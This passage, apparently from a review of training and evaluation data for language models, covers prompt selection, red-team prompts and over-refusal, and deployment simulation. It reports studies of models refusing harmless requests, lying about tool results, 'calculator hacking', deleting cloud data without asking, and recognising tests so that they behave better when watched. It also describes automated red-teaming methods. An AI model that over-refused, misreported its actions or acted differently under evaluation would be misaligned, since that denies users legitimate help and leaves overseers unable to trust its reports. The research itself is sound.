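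The developer could check the reward model directly and inexpensively. After each round, people could compare 400 random pairs of responses to evolved prompts, and the developer could count how often the reward model agreed with them. This would estimate the agreement rate to within about five percentage points, and a fall from one round to the next would show when to retrain the reward model.

### Selecting prompts or drawing them at random

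*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection without rewriting, using four models of at most 7 billion parameters and fixed pools of 10,000 existing examples. Its active method picked the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain, and then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in β × log(π/π₀), the quantity that replaces the reward in DPO. The paper compared this method with random selection under the same labelling budget, and all the judges were models.

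Active selection gave no consistent advantage. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. When GPT-5 judged the largest model on general instructions, the version trained with random selection won 54.7% of comparisons with the starting model, and the version trained with active selection won 49.0%. Active selection also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9.

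Active selection helped most clearly where training was prone to collapse. In one case, a 2-billion-parameter model trained for harmlessness gave shorter and shorter answers until all 16 sampled responses were empty. The reward model still rated its responses above the starting model's more than 70% of the time. For this combination of model and judge, random selection lowered accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. But active selection did not always prevent collapse. In one test on general instructions with a weak judge, it lowered accuracy by an average of 9.4 points, while random selection raised it by 1.1.

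Other studies do find gains. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, rank prompts by how strongly a reward model distinguishes between the responses:

preference variance = average of (P(A preferred to B) − ½)², over pairs of responses

Preference variance is close to zero for the prompt "Are you an AI assistant?", because the model's answers are nearly all alike. It is high for a question about hacking a computer, which the model might answer with either a refusal or instructions. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. The model therefore can't learn much from a prompt with almost no variance, although the proof doesn't guarantee that it will learn something useful from a high-variance one.

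Guo and colleagues trained two models on two datasets, using either the highest-variance half of the prompts or a random half. Models trained on the high-variance half scored 0.2 to 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval, after adjusting for length, and 1.2 to 2.4 points higher on Arena-Hard. These scores came from model judges and have no error bars. In another test, training on the top tenth of UltraFeedback's labelled prompts scored 34.3% on AlpacaEval, compared with 32.5% for training on all of them. Guo and colleagues describe those labels as human, but the dataset's published title refers to "AI feedback".

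They also tried choosing prompts by the largest reward gap between two responses, which is essentially eva's informativeness score. This gave win rates 1 to 2 points lower than choosing by preference variance. The gap depends only on the two most extreme responses, so a single scoring mistake can make it large.

The labels in Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, came from people. Their learner estimates the difference in reward between two responses, along with a margin of error, and asks about the pair with the greatest

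remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|

If the estimate is 3 ± 2, the remaining uncertainty is −1, so the learner can already tell which response is better. If it is 0.2 ± 1, the remaining uncertainty is 0.8, and a rating would be more useful. On a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, a reward model trained on comparisons chosen by this rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than one trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. The reward model was only a linear layer on a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, and Zhao and Jun did not train a policy with it.

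Zhao and Jun's rule tends to pick close calls, which provide the most information about preferences where the reward model's predictions are still uncertain. Close calls are also the hardest for people to judge, as the robot experiments with nearly identical options showed. Guo and colleagues' rule instead picks prompts with clear winners, which give a policy strong training signals from a judge that can already identify the better response. The timing of the responses may also matter. Oh and colleagues' models wrote new responses throughout training, so even random pairs reflected the model's current behavior, whereas Guo and colleagues prepared their pairs in advance.

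All three studies chose among prompts that already existed. Oh and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that ranking a pool of ordinary prompts is worthwhile for small models, but they don't show whether generating new prompts is. Generated prompts still need a random baseline, so a developer who generates many prompts and keeps the highest scorers should compare them with the same number of generated prompts chosen at random.

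The overhead of selection may also matter less when people do the rating, since a few minutes of computing can cost less than an expert's time. But selection saves money only if it reduces the number of ratings needed, and Oh and colleagues found no sign that it reliably would.

### Reward models from real conversations

Real users can supply judgements as well as prompts. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. A language model sorted the user's next message after a response into one of five categories, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. These labels took the place of comparisons between pairs of responses. The judgements came from people who had wanted an answer, but a model interpreted them.

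In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues inferred implicit approval of some responses from the surrounding conversation and dropped the messages that remained neutral, leaving 186,000 rated responses.

Peng and colleagues compared the resulting reward models with eight conventional ones. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest score, 69.7%, on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style. The best conventional model scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, the larger model scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight conventional models. Peng and colleagues also used the larger model to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts from a separate collection. Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 55.7% to 63.5%, compared with 57.7%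 when ArmoRM supplied the rewards. This suggests that judgements from real conversations can be useful for other prompts, although a model judged Llama's answers. It doesn't show that real prompts are better than generated ones, because the reward models also differed in their base models, training methods and amounts of data.

Drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users consistently improved accuracy. More users bring a wider range of requests and opinions, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

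Even a dataset of real conversations can have a skewed mix of tasks. WildReward learns only from conversations in which the user reacted, so if people complain more readily about broken code than about dull poems, code will make up a larger share of the training data than of actual use.

A user's reaction can also differ from the judgement a developer wants. For example, some users objected when a chatbot correctly refused a request. A language model found about 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the labels, and Peng and colleagues corrected them. Leaving them uncorrected changed which kind of mistake the smaller reward model mostly made. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts that call for a refusal and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts that call for help.

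## What safety training on synthetic red-team prompts does to ordinary requests

When Peng and colleagues accepted users' complaints about refusals, their reward model came to favour helpfulness too strongly. Safety training can instead make a model refuse too much, because much of it uses red-team prompts, which are requests written to draw out harmful behaviour. *STAR* (2024) distinguishes red teaming from innocuous use of a system by this intent. Developers use the prompts to find a model's failures, then train the model on safe responses to those prompts. Most users of the finished model mean no harm, but some of their requests look much like red-team prompts.

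### What the generators select for

At first, people wrote most of these prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's red-teaming exercises. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write questions for another and used a classifier to predict which replies were offensive. Of the half a million questions generated from a simple instruction, 3.7% (18,444) drew replies classified as offensive.

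Perez and colleagues also trained the generator to maximise predicted offensiveness. With the weakest penalty for drifting from its starting point, more than 40% of its questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the generator kept repeating one kind of question that worked. Later generators therefore also select for diversity.

A generator that selects prompts for the harm a classifier predicts also picks up the classifier's mistakes. In an example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), someone asks how to find out whether a cat is a good friend, the chatbot replies that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier rates the reply 99% likely to be toxic. A developer who trained on such examples without checking them could make a model cautious about answering questions about pets.

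*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) added a third objective, coverage of categories. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of risk and ten styles of request. A new prompt replaces the current one in a cell if a judge model rates the response it draws out as less safe. A filter discards prompts too similar to the ones they came from. Without the filter, 99% of the archive's prompts succeeded instead of 92%, but they were much more alike. Each risk gets the same number of cells however common it is in real use, so an archive can cover every category and still be very different from the requests made in deployment.

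In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic on 42,496 red-team prompts written by people and 140,335 written by a model, then added another 491,142 generated prompts for reinforcement learning. People had written about 6% of the red-team prompts used in that last stage. That stage also used about 610,000 prompts meant to train helpfulness, so red-team prompts made up just over half of the total.

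### The same words with different intentions

Suppose users often send an assistant one ambiguous request, like the earlier question about opening a locked car, and word it identically each time. In deployment, 1% of the people who send it are malicious. In the generated set, the figure is 50%. Helping is worth +1 if the user is benign and −20 if the user is malicious, and refusing is worth 0. The expected value of helping is then

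- in deployment: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = +0.79
- in the generated set: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 20 = −9.5

Refusing becomes better than answering when more than 1 in 21 users is malicious. A policy that learned from the generated set would always refuse, turning away 990 harmless users in every 1,000 to stop 10 malicious ones. A larger model could do no better, because the requests are worded identically and differ only in the user's hidden intent.

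Even if the developer mixes in real examples, training still favors refusal once the generated set supplies more than about 8% of the examples of this request.

The hidden intent plays the same part as the black ice in Jiang and colleagues' driving experiment, but extending their result to red-team prompts is an inference, because no experiment appears to have varied only the share of malicious users behind identical requests. Raters can't see the intent either, so the generated set affects their judgements only through what they assume. A rater who knows that a request came from a red-team exercise may assume the user is malicious. A developer who labels everything from the generator as harmful builds the same assumption into the labels.

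### Judgements and responses matter too

*Constitutional AI* provides some evidence that the prompts alone do not cause over-refusal. Anthropic's earlier assistant often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues attribute this to their raters, who rewarded evasion because they had been asked to choose the more harmless response. For the new assistant, a language model judged harmlessness using written principles, some of which discouraged overreaction.

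All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts. The assistant trained on the earlier human ratings seems to have grown more evasive during training, while the one trained on the model's judgements was almost never evasive. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two assistants started from different models. When trained for too long, the second assistant became harsh or answered most red-team prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

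The wording of the training responses also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits typical safety responses into a boilerplate refusal and an explanation for it. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe. Kim and Kim argue that the boilerplate encourages a model to rely on superficial cues, so that it confuses "Where can I shoot a good photo?" with a question about shooting someone.

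*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains that harmful training prompts also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to associate these phrases, as well as the harmful content, with refusing. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that, in the model's representations, wrongly refused prompts are more similar to malicious prompts than ordinary harmless prompts are. Training a model to refuse malicious prompts therefore tends to make it refuse harmless prompts that it represents similarly.

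Models can also learn superficial cues from the responses they are supposed to prefer. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the same 10,000 safety prompts and changed only the source of the responses. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. Yet attacks on the resulting models succeeded more often than attacks on models that had learned only from their own responses. The likely reason is that the models had learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of what made a response safe.

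### How often models refuse harmless requests

*XSTest* (2023) introduced one of the first tests for over-refusal, made up of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. One version of Llama 2 called a question about how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful" and did not answer it. The paper attributed such failures to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words.

Newer tests use harder prompts. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 generated prompts that human annotators had judged sensitive but safe to answer. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the generator kept only prompts that at least one model had refused.

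Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of mistake in 21 models with public weights. These are their results for five of them on OR-Bench, a collection of borderline requests, with a language model as judge:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
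| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). A model can therefore do well on both, as Qwen did, or badly on both, as Airavata did. There could still be a trade-off within a single model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how strengthening a model's safety training can make it reject harmless questions, such as how to "kill a python process" (stop a computer program).

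Over-refusal also affects some groups more than others. On another test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish.

More recent models still make these mistakes. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening 200 biological sequences, of which 100 were stand-ins for toxins and 100 were harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 toxin stand-ins and 37 harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Even the refusals on toxin stand-ins hindered the screening, which is meant to catch dangerous sequences.

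In other tests, unsafe help is the larger problem. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. They scored each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, with 0 for anything unsafe. On the ambiguous versions, 20 models averaged 0.48, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 0.63. When a model answered both the benign and the ambiguous version of a task safely, its score was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one. Most of the loss on ambiguous requests therefore came from unsafe answers rather than excessive caution.

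All these tests measure finished models, so they can't show how much over-refusal comes from generated prompts. That takes a training experiment.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

The most common remedy is to train on harmless requests that look harmful. Zhang and colleagues generated such requests by having one language model write prompts and a second judge whether each was really unsafe. They kept a prompt if at least one of several other models refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. They then trained base models on about 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 of these prompts. The training responses explained which readings of a request were safe, answered the request under those readings, and warned about the rest.

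The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses to harmful requests from Sorry-Bench and to harmless requests from the hard part of OR-Bench and from FalseReject's test set.

| Model and training data | Harmful requests | Harmless, OR-Bench | Harmless, FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, general instructions | 94.7 | 44.6 | 57.4 |
| The same with look-alikes | 95.6 | 64.7 | 98.8 |
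| Qwen-2.5 7B, general instructions | 91.8 | 53.3 | 65.5 |
| The same with look-alikes | 94.7 | 77.5 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, reasoning examples | 32.9 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| The same with look-alikes | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The look-alikes made models trained on general instructions much less likely to refuse harmless requests, with no loss of safety on this test. Models trained on reasoning examples had been complying with harmful requests too often, and the look-alikes made them far safer.

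Two details weaken these results. For Llama-3 8B trained on general instructions, the gain was 41 points on FalseReject's own test but only 20 on OR-Bench, so some of the improvement may be specific to prompts from this generator. The scoring also counts a safe partial answer as acceptable for both harmful and harmless requests, so a model that gave only safe partial answers would score 100% on both. The training responses are written in something close to that style.

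How developers filter harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones also affects what a model can learn from them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates 18 types of these prompts, including figurative language, historical discussion and satire. It then removes prompts that a classifier labels harmful and those for which the model in training did not produce an acceptable answer. The second filter probably excludes the requests the model is most likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues instead keep only prompts that at least one model refuses.

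Harmless look-alikes teach a model to notice differences in wording or context, so they can't help when a harmful request and a harmless one match in both. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the WildJailbreak training set has 82,728 harmful adversarial prompts and 78,710 harmless ones that resemble them. If an ambiguous request made up the same share of both groups, just over half of its appearances would be malicious, and refusing would still be the better choice in the earlier calculation.

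Real traffic could supply more realistic proportions, but a controlled comparison between adding real requests and adding generated look-alikes appears to be missing.

### Rewarding safe partial answers

Another remedy is to give the model options besides helping fully and refusing, such as answering without the risky details. Suppose this partial answer is worth +0.6 when the user is benign and −0.5 when the user is malicious. In the generated set it averages 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.05, which beats both refusing and helping fully. In deployment it averages +0.59, so a policy trained on the generated set now loses 0.20 per request compared with full help, instead of 0.79.

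*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward OpenAI used to train GPT-5. One model scores how safe a response is and another scores how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A bare refusal gets a low reward because it isn't helpful, but a refusal that offers a useful alternative can get a high one.

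Yuan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary refusal training in two models that otherwise had the same training. For 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people compared the models' responses without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. This is better evidence about ordinary users than most of the studies above, because both the prompts and the judgements came from people. But the models differed in their reward and training responses, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of generated training prompts.

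Partial answers can also be unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely. If the partial answer in the calculation above were worth less than −0.6 with a malicious user, refusing would again be the best policy on the generated set.

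### How generated prompts differ from real ones

Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with ones written by paid human adversaries, so neither set came from ordinary users. One version of their trained generator matched the human questions in difficulty and variety, but its questions were less often offensive. The classifier judged 36% of the human questions to be offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of those from the simple instruction and at most 19% of those from trained generators.

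Some widely used prompt sets are repetitive. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests that a language model wrote. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% were nearly identical to another request in the set. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combined AdvBench with other collections, removed near-duplicates and still kept 360 of the 520, so the amount of repetition depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

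Golchin and Wetter also argue that these prompts rely on openly alarming words that real attackers would avoid. That would help explain why models trained on similar prompts react to vocabulary. However, they compare the prompts' wording with a general description of real attacks, not with a sample of them.

Ambiguous requests seem to be especially hard to generate. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts for *OpenSafeIntent*, and its ambiguous versions were often too malicious or too benign. Another model had to check them and send the failures back for correction. Without that step, a generator would produce too few ambiguous requests, the cases where a realistic mix matters most.

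*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compared harmful posts from the forum 4chan with versions rewritten by language models. In 184 pairs, models behaved much the same whether they received the original or the rewrite. But the rewrites deliberately kept the meaning of the originals, so the test can't show whether a generator would choose the same topics as real users. No study appears to have tested whether people rate responses to generated harmful requests differently from responses to real ones.

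### When raters disagree about harm

People often disagree about whether the same conversation is safe. In an example from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. 70% of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

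According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If three raters were drawn at random from a large group with the same opinions as these 104 raters, about 37% of the time most of them would not call the conversation unsafe, so the label would depend partly on which raters were drawn. DICES collected many more ratings. *SimBench* (2025) describes part of the DICES data, with 990 adversarial conversations and an average of 72 responses per question.

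Using experts doesn't remove the problem. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that experts and a diverse group of raters differed systematically in how they judged generated images. The experts considered some violent images unsafe that the other raters considered safe.

Model judges disagree too, mainly about what counts as harmful help. Al Hasan and Biswas found that two judges gave very similar measurements of over-refusal but substantially different ones of harmful compliance. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that got models to help with cyberattacks, an automatic judge counted every one as a success, while human experts agreed on 80% to 94%, depending on the model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that such inconsistency makes models and defences harder to compare. Labelling training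 data with the stricter judge will also teach the model to refuse more.

### What ordinary traffic leaves out

The main argument for adversarial data is that ordinary traffic contains too few severe cases to learn from. If a dangerous kind of request appears once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of including even one. Waiting for more real examples would mean learning from harm that had already happened.

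Training on generated attacks can also work well against further attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on safe responses to 1,200 prompts from their archives. On 300 held-out prompts from the same generator, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the trained model still reached 39%, which better indicates how it would handle attackers who adapt. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, and its helpfulness score fell slightly, from 0.518 to 0.513. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the drop to training only with adversarial prompts and expect that adding ordinary ones would prevent it, but they didn't test this. None of these measures focused on harmless requests that look harmful, where over-refusal is most likely.

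Whether a skewed mix leads to over-refusal also depends on how bad the harm would be. In the earlier calculation, helping a malicious user did 20 times as much harm as helping a benign user did good. If it did more than 99 times as much, refusing would be right even with only 1% of users malicious, so the generated set would teach the correct policy. Developers can therefore over-represent malicious users more safely for requests that could lead to mass casualties than for questions about locks or medicines, where the harm is usually smaller and most people have a good reason to ask.

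## How well test scenarios predict behaviour in deployment

Ratings of generated scenarios are useful only if a model behaves in those scenarios as it would in real use. Suppose a model answers carefully in 95% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 70% of all other cases. If it recognises every generated scenario, raters will find carelessness in 5% of responses, while users will get it in 30%. Training on those ratings could raise the 95% to 100% and leave the 70% unchanged, because a model that is careful only when it recognises a test earns the same reward as one that is always careful. Similarly, in CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward.

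The main studies of this problem measure finished models and use other language models as judges. None of the studies described below trained a reward model on people's ratings of scenarios that the system had recognised as tests, so any conclusions drawn from them about such ratings are inferences.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour before release. The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

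1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare.

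Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The conversation openings come from real users, so any errors show what can go wrong even when the topics and wording are right. A model judge checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about a tool's results. The data excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files.

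The forecasts were compared with two baselines. One used the previous model's rates as the prediction. The other used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic. The rates could still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, but the prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories.

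In those nine categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they drew no unsafe responses from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten and the challenging prompts in seven. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

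Across 60 combinations of category and model, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that rates would not change.

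The simulation can also find new problems. Williams and colleagues report that, before the release of GPT-5.1, it would have revealed "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. But they ran that test in retrospect, and calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the period.

A random sample of ordinary traffic misses most rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of detection at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the skew, as in importance weighting.

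### Where the forecasts failed

The simulation did not beat the assumption of unchanged rates overall (p = 0.66). These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
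| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count:

score = −[k × log(p) + (1 − k) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, k is the real rate, and a lower score is better. An error by a given factor raises the score more when the behaviour is common. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on made-up facts almost cancelled out. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, where the simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

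The simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The team froze its forecasts before looking at the real GPT-5.4 data, though it had improved the method after the model's release. The team later found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the error raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

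To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

The first factor measures the effect of a different mix of conversations, and the second the effect of a test environment that differs from deployment, since the model and the mix stay the same. If the environment had matched deployment perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the rate of calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the system serving real users. They have since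 fixed this.

A scenario generator could have the same problem. It might match the mix of topics in real requests exactly but leave out the tools the model has, the ways those tools fail or the instructions it works under. Reweighting can't correct this, because the model would behave differently in generated scenarios than in real ones of the same kind. If raters saw 100,000 responses from the GPT-5.4 simulation, about two would show calculator hacking instead of 35, and a reward model would have little chance to learn to penalise it. A developer can check for this by running a deployed model on the generated scenarios and comparing its behaviour with the logs.

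### Simulating an agent's tools

The surroundings matter most for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. A developer can't safely let an untested model act on live systems, so a second language model has to make up the results. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A model judge saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had four kinds of help:

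- the original run, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The original run helps less when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, and a wholly invented scenario has no original run. Later results were also slightly weaker. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that simulated runs passed as real 42% of the time. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than its predecessor. OpenAI's internal monitoring then found an increase of similar size.

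### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't see a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Peng and colleagues used to train reward models. People had these conversations with much older models in 2023 and 2024.

The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, slightly better than chance. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the judge couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

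Old public conversations can therefore give a rough idea of which failures are common. Developers could use them as starting points for scenarios or to check the mix of scenarios a generator produces. The result may not extend to other companies' models, since WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT, and it doesn't cover agents that use tools.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

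One way to measure evaluation awareness is to search a model's reasoning and responses for mentions of being tested. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. Another is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or real use. This measures an ability the model may not use while it works. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the first measure as a lower bound on awareness and the second as probably closer to an upper bound.

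Williams and colleagues used both on GPT-5.2. They also counted "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model's work will be graded or monitored.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model mentions being tested for misalignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8%, in tests for misalignment |
| The model reasons about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

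In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. For example, the model labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

The figures near 100% are partly due to the format of the traditional tests, which included maths competition questions and coding exercises. The model often relied on cues such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py" to recognise them. Some real conversations also looked like tests, mostly because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Recognising a test does not always change what a model does, but model judges more often concluded that awareness of being tested had affected the model's decisions in tests for misalignment than in simulated deployments.

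Telling a model that its users are real doesn't reliably stop it from treating a scenario as a possible test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models whose instructions described a real deployment still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in an evaluation. The wording of the prompts seems to have affected these estimates more than the instructions did.

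Good results are also harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote after reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until raters stop finding faults could unintentionally teach it to do this.

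### Cues in the task and cues in the surroundings

A model may recognise a test because the task is unusual or because the surroundings look fake. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separated these causes. The study used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of tool calls. In Petri's basic form, the auditor may invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so the team gave the tested model instructions and tools closely based on those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

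They then summarised real tasks that the institute's staff had given to Claude Code and had the simulator recreate them. Because both the real and simulated tasks were ordinary, a model could identify the simulation only from its environment. Most models did worse than chance at telling the recreations from the real sessions, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

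The models could still recognise scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. In their reasoning, they often noted that these situations were more sensitive than ordinary coding work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 26.5% of these scenarios without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the pre-release Opus model, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

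Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable and needn't invalidate a test. If a deployed model received the same request from a real person, it would have the same reason to be suspicious and would probably behave the same way. This argument depends on the test having the same mix of tasks as deployment. Raters who see mostly high-stakes scenarios would learn how the model behaves when it is suspicious, but it may not often be suspicious in ordinary use.

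Petri's auditor can go back and try again when the model mentions a test. This lowers the number of mentions in the final transcript, but the model may still have suspected a test in the remaining branch without writing it down. A developer who discarded every generated scenario whose transcript mentioned a test would have the same problem.

### Making scenarios more lifelike

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested two ways of improving Petri's realism in September 2026. The first, critique refinement, spends more computing power on each thing the auditor does:

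1. The auditor writes four versions of its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the model under test explains how to make each one look more like real use.
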